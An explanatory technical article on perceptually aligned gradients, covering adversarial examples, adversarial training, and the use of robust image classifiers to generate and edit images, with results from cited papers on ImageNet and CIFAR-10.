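# Perceptually aligned gradients and the use of robust classifiers as optimization targets

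## What optimizing an image against a classifier means

An image classifier is a computer model, learned from labelled examples, that takes in a picture and returns a score for each category in a fixed list. Optimizing an image against a classifier means holding the model fixed, picking a category such as "dog", and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the score for that category. With a classifier trained in the usual way, the score soon reaches near-certainty while the picture gains little except faint static. With a classifier trained to withstand small malicious changes to its inputs, the same procedure tends to add a muzzle, ears and fur. Researchers call this behaviour *perceptually aligned gradients*, because the changes that raise the score fastest are changes that a person recognizes as belonging to the class.

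A classifier used this way is a learned predicate, a trained model used to test whether an input has some property. Searching for inputs that the classifier scores highly may produce inputs that have the property, or inputs that merely score well. The dog that appears in the picture suggests that robust training, meaning training against malicious changes, pushes the search towards inputs that have the property. The strength of this effect depends on how the training changes the model's gradients.

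### Scores, gradients and distances

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers x, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. From x and its parameters θ, the classifier computes one score per class, also called a logit. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the probabilities fit the correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so it is near zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as it approaches zero. Training computes how the loss changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to lower it.

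Optimizing an image against a classifier means repeatedly changing the image in small steps along or against an input gradient, while the classifier's parameters stay fixed. The input gradient, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the image. A small step along the gradient of the loss for the label y lowers the probability the classifier assigns to y, and a small step against the gradient of the loss for some other class t raises the probability it assigns to t.

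How far an image has moved depends on how distance is measured. L2 distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. If the values in the photograph above are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and each one changes by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the L∞ distance is about 0.004 and the L2 distance is about 1.5. A perturbation radius, written ε, therefore means little unless the distance measure is also given.

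Changes too small to see can make a standard classifier, trained only on unaltered examples, misclassify an image. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) produces one in a single step. The method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, takes the sign of each entry, and adds ε times the result to the image. The paper's best-known example is an altered photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a version that steers the classifier towards a chosen class t by subtracting ε times the sign of the gradient of the loss for t.

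Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect using a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. The total effect grows in proportion to n, which is very large for images, even though no input moves by more than ε. With an L∞ radius of ε = 0.25, this change raised the error of a simple linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, on images that people can still read.

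### Training on the worst case

The standard remedy puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data and Δ is the set of permitted perturbations, typically everything within a given L2 or L∞ radius. Ordinary training minimizes the same average without the inner maximum. With the maximum in place, the parameters have to do well on the worst version of each example that an attacker could make inside the training radius. No formula gives that worst version for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

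1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a step of fixed size that raises the loss. Under L∞ the step follows the sign of each gradient entry; under L2 it follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length.
4. If the step has left the permitted region, return to the nearest point inside it.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times, then update the parameters on the altered image with its correct label.

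PGD could in principle miss a much worse perturbation. Mądry and colleagues looked for one by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. The experiment is evidence for this but not a proof, and it doesn't cover other kinds of attack. Randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over random noise added to the input, gives a provable radius within which no perturbation changes the smoothed classifier's prediction.

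The loop also generates images when it lowers the loss of a desired label instead of raising the loss of the correct one, and the radius is large enough for the image to change visibly. An experiment therefore has a training radius and a search radius, which can differ greatly.

### Filters and targets

Suppose a classifier for "contains a dog" wrongly accepts 1% of dogless photographs. If we use it to filter pictures that people took for other reasons, we should expect about ten mistakes per thousand dogless photographs. If we instead optimize an image to raise the classifier's score, we can predict very little from the 1% error rate, because the search looks for the highest score rather than sampling photographs at the rate at which cameras produce them. If some strange pattern of pixels scores higher than every real dog, a good enough search will find it, however rare such inputs are in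 ordinary life.

In an early demonstration, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that optimized images could fool a network that misclassified only 0.94% of handwritten test digits. The images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly mutates candidates and keeps those that score best, without needing gradients. Within 50 generations, every run had produced images for each digit that looked nothing like it but that the network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. Even after many rounds of adding such images to the training data as a separate class and retraining, new searches still found images that fooled the digit networks.

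Two measures for evaluating generated images use a standard classifier called Inception. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) proposed the Inception Score (IS), which is the exponential of the average divergence between the label probabilities for one image and the label probabilities averaged over all the images. It is high when the classifier labels each image confidently and the images spread over many labels. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean m and covariance C of the network's internal activations on generated images with the mean m′ and covariance C′ on real ones. The distance is ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½), so lower is better.

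With 1,000 classes, IS can range from 1 to 1,000. In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) measured about 64 for real photographs from ImageNet, the dataset Inception learned its classes from. They then started from random noise and followed the input gradient towards each class in turn. The resulting images scored 986, though they resemble nothing. Salimans and colleagues had found that their score agreed well with human judgment of image quality, and Barratt and Sharma accept that it does over much of its normal range of use. They also warn that choosing whichever model or setting scores best optimizes the score too, though more weakly than following the gradient. This selection becomes more like direct optimization as the number of candidates grows.

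### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) invented a data set simple enough to work out by hand why resistance to tiny changes should make the gradient point towards dogs. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Its first coordinate, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d further coordinates is drawn from N(ηy, 1), a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

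With d = 100, η = 0.3 and p = 0.95, the strong feature x₁ alone gives 95% accuracy. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 62% of the time. The average of the 100 weak features also has mean 0.3y, but because they are independent, averaging cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. The average has the wrong sign only when it is at least three standard deviations off in the wrong direction, so its sign predicts the label correctly 99.9% of the time. Training for accuracy alone should therefore favour the average over x₁.

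If an adversary can shift every coordinate by up to 0.6, an L∞ radius of 2η, it can lower each weak feature by 0.6 when the label is +1, which moves the feature's mean from 0.3 to −0.3. The weak features then have exactly the distribution they would have had under the label −1, so the averaging rule's accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The strong feature only moves from 1 to 0.4, so its sign doesn't change and it still predicts the label with 95% accuracy.

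Any classifier that beats 95% accuracy on ordinary inputs has the same weakness, because it has to follow the weak features when they disagree with x₁, and the adversary can make them disagree whenever x₁ is right. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with error rate δ on ordinary inputs has accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p) under this attack, which is 19δ here. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that matches the averaging rule's ordinary accuracy is less than 3% accurate.

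Adversarial training removes the weak features. For a rule that adds up weighted coordinates, the worst shift of size ε lowers the correct class's score by ε for every unit of weight on any coordinate. Here ε is 0.6. A unit of weight on a weak feature raises that score by only 0.3 on average, so the shift more than cancels it. x₁ is right 95% of the time, so a unit of weight on it adds 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 on average, which is more than the shift subtracts. Tsipras and colleagues proved, for a standard type of linear classifier, that minimizing the adversarial loss leaves zero weight on every weak feature.

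Gradient ascent on the score for +1 changes an input differently under the two rules. A typical −1 input has x₁ = −1 and weak features scattered around −0.3. Under the averaging rule, the gradient is 1/100 in each weak coordinate and zero in x₁. All hundred weak features therefore rise slightly, none by more than its ordinary scatter, while x₁, the one conspicuous coordinate, stays at −1. This corresponds to the static over the unchanged photograph. Under the robust rule, the gradient is 1 in x₁ and zero elsewhere, so x₁ rises from −1 to +1 and the weak features don't change. The result has the most visible mark of the class +1, which corresponds to the muzzle and ears.

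The robust rule still misclassifies one ordinary input in twenty, far more than the rule it replaces, and ascent leads to inputs like those. The search ends at an input with x₁ = +1 and weak features around −0.3. By Bayes' rule, the odds are more than three million to one that such an input, if it occurred naturally in the toy distribution, would have the label −1 and be one of the 5% in which the strong feature has the wrong sign. By the same arithmetic, the averaging rule's doctored input, with x₁ = −1 and weak features around +0.3, would very probably be a +1 if it occurred naturally. So if the search against the robust rule seems to succeed where the search against the averaging rule fails, it is because the observer also judges by x₁. Robust training has matched the target to what such an observer notices, but it has not made the search find typical members of the class.

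How much of the toy example carries over to photographs is debatable, especially the unavoidable tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues that the classes in real image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and attributes the loss of accuracy seen in practice to current training methods. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, Tsipras and colleagues got 92.2% accuracy from standard training and 86.5% from adversarial training at an L∞ radius of 4/255. Under attack at that radius, accuracy fell to 0.08% with standard training and 57.8% with adversarial training.

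### The same split in photographs

Tsipras and colleagues also plotted the input gradients of real networks as images, only rescaling them and clipping extreme values. The gradients of standard classifiers looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained classifiers followed edges and other parts of the object that a person would pick out. They then ran PGD from test images with a large search radius. Standard classifiers yielded noisy versions of the original image, while robust classifiers yielded images that could often pass for members of another class. Ross and Doshi-Velez had earlier gotten similar effects on digits and characters by penalizing the size of the input gradient during training.

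In that experiment, the search radius was much larger than the training radius. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes such as "dog" and "bird", the L2 training radius was 1 and the search radius was 40. On CIFAR-10, they were 0.314 and 4.7. Tsipras and colleagues point out that training at the larger radii would have been impossible, because a change of that size can turn an image into a real member of another class. The training objective therefore constrains the classifier only close to the data, and it does not guarantee the recognizable animals that appear much farther away. The evidence for them was a set of pictures that Tsipras and colleagues called exploratory, but Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues soon built an image-making toolkit on the effect in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019).

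The toy model also assumes that weak features carry real information about the label. The analogy would fail if a standard network were sensitive to invisible changes only because it was trained on too few examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f of the image x, and call it useful if it correlates with the label y, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive after an adversary applies the worst permitted perturbation to each image, and non-robust otherwise. Each weak coordinate in the toy model is non-robust, since the perturbation changes its average from 0.3 to −0.3.

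"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment that assigned each CIFAR-10 training image a new class at random. PGD altered the image within an L2 radius of 0.5 until a standard classifier assigned it to the new class, and the image was relabelled to match. To a person, the images still look ordinary and the labels look meaningless, such as a dog marked "ship". A new network trained on this data set nevertheless classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, with a radius of 3, it classified 87.9% correctly, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

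A harsher version gave every image the label of the next class, so that all dogs, for example, were labeled "frog". The visible content then consistently matched the wrong label, and a network that learned from it would misclassify almost every real test image. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust classifier instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5.8%, and the new network mostly learned the shifted labels from the visible content.

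The opposite manipulation removes the invisible features. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues began with an unrelated image and altered it until a robust network's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to the original. What the robust network ignores should then carry no information about the label. They trained a new network on these rebuilt images by the standard method, with no adversary involved, and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with and without attack:

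| Training data and method | No attack | L2 radius 0.25 | L2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training (radius 0.5) | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Images rebuilt from a robust network, standard training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images rebuilt from a standard network, standard training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

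Changing the data alone produced a good part of the robustness, and the last row shows that the rebuilding process was not responsible. Much of a standard network's fragility therefore comes from patterns that really predict the label. A larger training set would not stop the network from using them, because it would be less accurate without them.

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out the gradient for a linear classifier when each class is a Gaussian cloud. It points along the difference between the class means, after the component in each direction is divided by the variance in that direction. If the means differ by 1 in a direction with variance 1 and by 0.1 in a direction with variance 0.01, the gradient has components 1 and 10, so ascent goes almost entirely in the second direction, where the means differ less. Robust training blends the learned covariance with that of a round cloud,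 which is roughly like adding the same variance in every direction. Adding 1 to both variances changes the components to 0.5 and about 0.1, so ascent moves mostly from one class towards the other.

The experiments have two known limitations. Gabriel Goh showed that the randomly relabelled images contain a little visible information about their new labels, so the harsher version is the cleaner test. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that exploit no predictive features, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Non-robust features therefore explain many of the ways a search can go wrong, but a search against a classifier without any of them could still go wrong in other ways.

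## Images generated from a single robust classifier

Tsipras and colleagues had altered photographs to move them out of their own class, without choosing a new one. Santurkar and colleagues instead lowered the loss of a chosen label, and used this single operation to build an image generator and several editing tools. In *MAGIC*, Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues (2023) credit Santurkar and colleagues with the first use of a robust classifier to synthesize images.

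The best image generators of the time were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs. GANs were hard to train, and most tasks needed their own design. Researchers had also tried to generate images of a class from standard classifiers, but they had to add extra terms that favoured natural-looking images. Santurkar and colleagues used neither a GAN nor these extra terms. For each data set, they adversarially trained one ResNet-50, a widely used network, under the L2 distance. They did no tuning and showed results for randomly selected images.

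### From a blurred seed to a picture

PGD without a random start always turns the same starting image into the same result, so a generator needs a supply of random starting images, or seeds. The procedure for a class y is:

1. Compute the mean μ of the training images in class y, and their covariance Σ, which records how each pair of pixel values varies together.
2. Draw a seed x₀ from the normal distribution N(μ, Σ).
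3. Run PGD from x₀ to minimize L(x, y), the loss for the label y, while keeping x within an L2 distance ε of x₀.
4. Output the final image.

For photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, Σ would have more than 22 billion entries. Santurkar and colleagues therefore shrank the photographs by a factor of four before fitting the distribution, then enlarged each seed by repeating its pixels. A draw from N(μ, Σ) amounts to the average image of the class plus a random mixture of the ways individual training images differ from it. Each seed is therefore a blurry image with the typical colours and rough layout of the class but no distinct object, and the object appears over the next 60 gradient steps.

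On ImageNet, the finished samples were 224 pixels wide and had an Inception Score (IS) of 259.0. BigGAN, then the strongest GAN, scored 233.1 at 256 pixels and 166.5 at 128 pixels. The samples' FID was 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4 at 128 pixels. These comparisons are rough because the image sizes differ. On CIFAR-10, the samples had an IS of 7.5, against 9.22 for BigGAN and 8.4 for an older GAN. Later generators do far better, including one from 2026 built on robust classifiers, so these results are now of interest mainly because the ImageNet samples beat BigGAN on IS but not on FID.

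Santurkar and colleagues explain the disagreement by noting that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, since PGD optimized each one to make a network confident. Adversarial examples made against one network often transfer, meaning that they fool other networks too. The Inception network used to compute IS learned the same 1,000 classes as the robust ImageNet classifier, so high confidence in one probably carries over to the other, and confident predictions raise IS. GANs have an advantage on FID because their training directly penalizes any difference from real images that the discriminator can detect.

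Barratt and Sharma also ran their search against Inception starting from images made by a GAN trained on CIFAR-10. The resulting images reached a score of 900 but looked no more natural. However, that search used the gradient of the network that computes the score, while the robust classifier's samples came from the gradient of a different network.

Inception could be confident about those samples because they contain faint patterns that influence both networks, or because they show the visible features of a class more strongly than real photographs do. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation, since perturbations made with a robust classifier carried little invisible information about the target class. But that experiment used a search radius of only 0.5, and nobody ran the corresponding test on the generated images. Under either explanation,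 the score of 259.0 is not evidence that the samples were more realistic than BigGAN's.

The lower IS on CIFAR-10 fits this account. Inception's classes don't match CIFAR-10's, and Barratt and Sharma found "moving van" and "milk can" among its ten most common predictions for real CIFAR-10 images. No single Inception class corresponds to CIFAR-10's "truck", so a classifier's confidence in that label doesn't carry over to one Inception class. Even so, a single robust classifier can score better than a generator on IS and worse on FID. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) lists one with an IS of 7.05 and an FID of 85.12 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.69 and 46.40 for Residual Flow, a generator that learns the probability of images directly.

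Part of the trouble may lie in the quantity that PGD optimizes. If f_k(x) is the classifier's score for class k, the log-probability of the target class y is

log p(y | x) = f_y(x) − log Σ_k exp f_k(x)

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, treat the sum Σ_k exp f_k(x) as a measure of how likely the image x is under the model, whatever its class. Since log p(y | x) is the target's score minus the log of this sum, following its gradient raises the target's score but also pushes the sum down. For example, if there are only two classes and both have a score of 5, lowering the other class's score to 1 raises the target's probability from 50% to 98% without changing the target's score. The sum falls from about 297 to 151, so by this measure the image becomes about half as likely. Wang and colleagues tried dropping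 the log-sum term, and also reversing its sign so that the search favours likely images, with random noise added at each step. Reversing the sign gave better samples from robust classifiers.

The classifier used to generate the ImageNet samples was only 45% accurate. The Inception networks that Barratt and Sharma tested were 76% to 78% accurate, yet a search against such a network produces unrecognizable images. The less accurate model is a worse filter, since it mislabels more than half of ordinary photographs, but it is a much better optimization target. Labelling a photograph of a terrier correctly requires telling it apart from several very similar breeds, while generating one only requires the gradient to add terrier features. Few viewers would notice if the ears belonged to a similar breed. Good pictures are therefore weak evidence that the classifier can separate similar classes correctly.

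### Editing images with the same gradients

The editing tools start from an existing image and differ in what the optimization may change. In the formulas below, x is the given image, x′ is the image being optimized, and m is a mask that equals 1 in the region to change and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means value-by-value multiplication.

Inpainting fills in a damaged region by minimizing

L(x′, y) + λ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂

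The first term favours images that the classifier assigns to the class y. The second, weighted by a constant λ, penalizes changes outside the damaged region. On Restricted ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues replaced a randomly placed patch, 60 pixels wide, with the image's average colour. In the examples they show as successes, the restored images closely resemble the originals in content. The method requires the object's class, which the classifier can usually predict from the damaged image. If the prediction is wrong, the search fills the gap with features of the wrong class.

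A robust classifier trained on just two classes, such as horses and zebras, can be used to translate images from one class to the other. The method starts from a photograph and minimizes L(x′, t) for the other class t, staying within a search radius of 60. It added stripes to horses, and also converted apples to oranges and summer landscapes to winter ones. It needs no matched pairs, such as photographs of the same field in both seasons, because the classifier only has to learn to tell the two classes apart.

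Super-resolution turns a small image into a larger, sharper one. The search starts from the small image x_L, enlarged by repeating pixels, and minimizes L(x′, y) within a short distance of this starting point. On Restricted ImageNet photographs shrunk eightfold, Santurkar and colleagues compared the results with the full-size originals using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error on which higher is better. They got 21.53, against 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard formula that enlarges images smoothly without using any learned knowledge of their content. This is about 5% less squared error. The visible improvement is larger, because the results look much sharper, especially in the parts of the picture that identify the class. However, the added detail may be wrong, because the search adds features that raise the class score whether or not the original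 animal had them.

Feature painting doesn't use the class scores at all. Its objective is to maximize

R(x′)_f − λ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖

where R(x′) is the list of activations in the network's last internal layer and f is the position of one of them. The idea comes from *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior* (2019), which found that raising a single activation of a robust network adds a consistent, recognizable feature to the image, such as stripes. The same procedure on a standard network often gives unintelligible results. Santurkar and colleagues used it to add grass or sky to chosen parts of a photograph. The training labels named only whole classes, so the network had formed these reusable visual parts without anyone labelling them.

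They also started the search from rough animal sketches by a graduate student with no training in art. The results looked like realistic animals and kept the main lines of the sketches.

Later systems combine robust gradients with other components. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, use these gradients to steer a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. Rouhsedaghat and colleagues took an existing method for creating variations of a single photograph and replaced its standard classifier with a robust one trained at an L2 radius of only 0.05. The FID improved from 75.90 to 60.99 for images of objects but worsened slightly for scenes, from 79.14 to 82.11. Both scores were much better after they also widened the patches that the method's discriminator compares from 9 to 21 pixels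 and added a network that controls the object's outline.

### Far outside the training radius

Most of these searches moved much farther from their starting points than the perturbations used in training did. The table gives both radii as L2 distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last column gives the number of search steps times the step length, which is the farthest the search could travel, with every step in the same direction.

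| Task and data set | Training radius | Search radius | Longest possible path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Generation, ImageNet | 3 | 40 | 60 |
| Generation, Restricted ImageNet | 3.5 | 40 | 60 |
| Changing a photograph's class, Restricted ImageNet | 3.5 | 300 | 500 |
| Translation, horses and zebras | 5 | 60 | 40 |
| Inpainting, Restricted ImageNet | 3.5 | 21 | 72 |
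| Super-resolution, Restricted ImageNet | 3.5 | 8 | 40 |

A change of L2 size 3, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a large photograph, moves each value by about 2 of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. A change of size 40 moves each by about 26 steps, and one of size 300 by about 197. In some experiments the search radius barely limited the search. The two-class translation search, for example, could travel at most 40, less than its radius of 60.

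The largest search radius, 300, barely limits the search. The code in the robustness library's *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, a software guide from the same research group, clips every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1, so two images of this size can't be more than about 388 apart. For a photograph whose values are spread evenly over that range, the most distant possible image is only about 296 away, so a radius of 300 excludes nothing. The images stayed recognizable because of the gradient, together with the starting photograph and the limited number of steps.

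Adversarial training gives no formal reason to expect this, since its objective covers only images within the training radius of a training photograph. A blurred seed and nearly every image on the path from it almost certainly lie outside these regions. A classifier could therefore satisfy the training objective perfectly and still have meaningless gradients there. Its accuracy on test photographs would not reveal the problem, because the images on the path are not photographs.

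Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. During adversarial training, PGD searches near the training photographs for images that the model misclassifies, and the training step corrects the model's scores for them. This resembles a way of training generative models in which the model produces images and is trained to score them lower than real ones. Standard training uses only real images, so it never corrects the scores of other images. But adversarial training makes its corrections only near the photographs, and we can't tell from this explanation how far from them the effect should extend.

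The evidence that the gradients stay meaningful at such distances is therefore empirical. The pattern held for small and large images, for classifiers with two to 1,000 classes, and for search radii from 8 to 300. Santurkar and colleagues also found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training radius from 0.5 to 1 made almost no difference to the results. But all of these classifiers were ResNet-50s trained on natural images, and the researchers mostly judged success by looking at the pictures. The results are a reason to try the same method on another kind of model or data, but not to assume that it will work there.

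### When "horse" means blue sky

Some of the inpainting results were wrong. In some of these, the new region fits the rest of the picture but differs from the original, while in others the error is obvious. Santurkar and colleagues call the plausible errors "good" failures, which may be true for someone making pictures. But they are worse than the obvious errors for someone who wants to know what the damaged photograph showed, because they can't be detected from the result. The objective makes such errors likely because it rewards a high class score and agreement outside the patch, and has no term for the missing content. The paper shows examples of both kinds but doesn't give their frequency.

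Santurkar and colleagues could turn zebras into horses using a classifier trained under the L2 distance, but not using one trained under L∞ on the same photographs. The L∞ classifier appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, so the search raised the score for "horse" without producing a plausible horse.

Robust training doesn't discourage a classifier from using a feature like this. If the horse photographs contain more blue sky than the zebra photographs, the background colour helps predict the label. An adversary also can't easily alter it, because turning a brown or green background blue takes a large change to many pixels, well beyond a small L∞ radius. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, blue sky is a useful and robust feature, and adversarial training doesn't distinguish it from features of the horse itself.

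In the toy data set of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust rule and the observer used the same conspicuous feature, but with the horses the classifier and the observer use different ones, and the search brings out the classifier's. Even when the results are good, the search is adding whatever the classifier has learned to treat as evidence for the class, which for the L2-trained classifier included a zebra's stripes. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs came to rely on different features, so the data alone didn't force the mistake. Neither training objective specified which of the available robust features to use.

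A person could at least see this error in the image, because images optimized against a robust classifier show what its score responds to. If a standard classifier had learned the same association, a search against it might have produced an image that looked like static, with no clue that the sky mattered. An automated search that keeps only the score would miss the error and record the blue sky as a success.

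Santurkar and colleagues blame the simplicity of the task, since a classifier that only has to separate two classes can do well while learning little about either. They note that GANs trained for translation also sometimes change the background instead of the animal. Their remedy is richer training data, and they produced translations towards "zebra" and "orange" with the classifier trained on all of ImageNet. Among 1,000 classes, many of them photographed outdoors, blue sky is a weak predictor of which animal is in the picture. But more classes help only when they break the association between background and class. A background that appears with only one class would remain a good, robust predictor however many classes there were.

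## Whether readable gradients and robustness imply each other

Santurkar and colleagues made their images only with adversarially trained networks, and used PGD both to train the networks and to make the images. The images could therefore be a by-product of one training method, with no general link to robustness.

Experiments since 2019 give good support for the claim that robustness by itself produces readable gradients. If it does, any method of making a classifier robust should also make it a better optimization target. The reverse often holds too, but a classifier can have readable gradients and still be far from robust, so a few optimized images are not enough to show that it can resist attack.

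### Robustness from random noise

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, repeated the image-making experiments with randomized smoothing, which needs no adversary. The method starts from a base network f that outputs class probabilities. The smoothed classifier's output at an image x is

f̂(x) = E[ f(x + n) ], with n drawn from N(0, σ²I)

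This is the average of the base network's probabilities over many copies of the image, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value. The base network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with the same kind of noise added.

To move an image x₀ towards a class t, Kaur and colleagues looked for the image x within an L2 distance of 40 that maximizes

E[ logit_t(x + n) ]

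No formula gives this average for a deep network, so Kaur and colleagues estimated its gradient. At each step they drew 20 noise vectors, computed the gradient of the target's logit at each noisy copy, and averaged the results. The search took 300 steps of length 0.7. They also tried minimizing the cross-entropy loss, as Santurkar and colleagues had done, but the results looked less like the target class. That fits Wang and colleagues' observation that raising a log-probability also pushes the image towards inputs the model treats as unlikely. The difference may also have come from a worse gradient estimate, since the one available for the cross-entropy loss was biased.

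The smoothed classifier added recognizable features of the target class, much as an adversarially trained network did, while a standard network produced a grainy version of the original photograph. The smoothed classifier also generated images of chosen ImageNet classes from blurred seeds, but these often lacked global coherence. For example, one generated solar dish was several overlapping dishes. The objective rewards evidence of a dish and doesn't penalize extra dishes.

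At a noise level of σ = 0.25, the search scattered class features across the image, while at σ = 1.0 it tended to produce one coherent object. Results at σ = 0.5 fell in between. A likely reason is that heavy noise hides small details, so only large structures still affect the average score. The number of noise samples mattered less. Using more than 20 made little difference, and even one sample per step gave only slightly less developed images, such as a terrier with fewer ears.

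For a linear classifier, we can see why training on noisy data would resemble adversarial training. Noise of variance σ² adds σ² to the variance of the data in every direction, and robust training has roughly the same effect in Ilyas and colleagues' setting of two Gaussian classes.

Kaur and colleagues also tried a base network trained with a form of adversarial training designed for smoothing. Such networks have much better guaranteed robustness, but the pictures looked about equally good, so readability doesn't simply rise with the size of the guarantee.

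### How far the guarantee reaches

Randomized smoothing comes with a proof. Let p₁ and p₂ be the smoothed probabilities of the two leading classes at x, and let Φ⁻¹ be the function that converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Whatever the base network, moving the image by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹ of any smoothed probability by at most d/σ. The leading class can therefore drop by at most d/σ on this scale while the runner-up rises by at most d/σ. The prediction can't change until these two movements close the gap, so it stays the same within the radius

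R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 2.33 and −2.33, and R is about 1.16. The search radius of 40 is more than 34 times as large. To certify a radius of 40 at this noise level, Φ⁻¹(p₁) would have to be 80, so p₁ would have to differ from 1 by less than one part in 10¹³⁹⁰, which no practical number of noise samples could establish.

The certificate therefore doesn't explain the pictures, just as the adversarial training objective didn't explain images found far outside the training radius. Its guarantee also covers only whether the prediction stays the same near x, not how an image looks once the prediction has changed.

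The training noise does reach much farther than 40. With σ = 0.5 and 150,528 values per image, a typical noise vector has an L2 length of about 194. But it points in a random direction, and its component along any one chosen direction is typically only about 0.5. Training on noisy photographs therefore shows the network almost none of the images along a path that turns a photograph into a terrier. Two quite different training methods nevertheless gave readable gradients at this distance, so the effect is probably not specific to training with PGD.

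### Penalizing the gradient itself

A third way to make a classifier robust, without noise or attacks, is to penalize the gradient of the loss with respect to the image during training. Over a small enough distance, the loss is nearly linear in the image, so Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack of size ε raises it by about ε times ‖∇ₓL‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Adding a multiple of this sum to the training loss should therefore limit what an attacker can do.

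Earlier attempts had produced disappointing results on large data sets, but Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba came close to the robustness of adversarial training on ImageNet in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024). They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, on unaltered photographs with this penalty, then tested it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that includes some that don't use gradients. At an L∞ radius of 4/255, its accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and 0% for standard training. On unattacked photographs, it scored 77.8%, slightly above the adversarially trained network's 77.2%. Each training batch took about 63% as much computation as in adversarial training.

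The gradient penalty's success depended on the network's activation functions, the nonlinear functions applied to each internal value. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so has a sharp corner at zero. The gradient of such a network changes in jumps, which makes a penalty on it hard to minimize by gradient descent. With the penalty, a ResNet-50 with ReLU reached only 6.8% accuracy under attack, but 30.0% after Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth function. Adversarial training reached 31.6% with ReLU and 32.6% with the smooth function.

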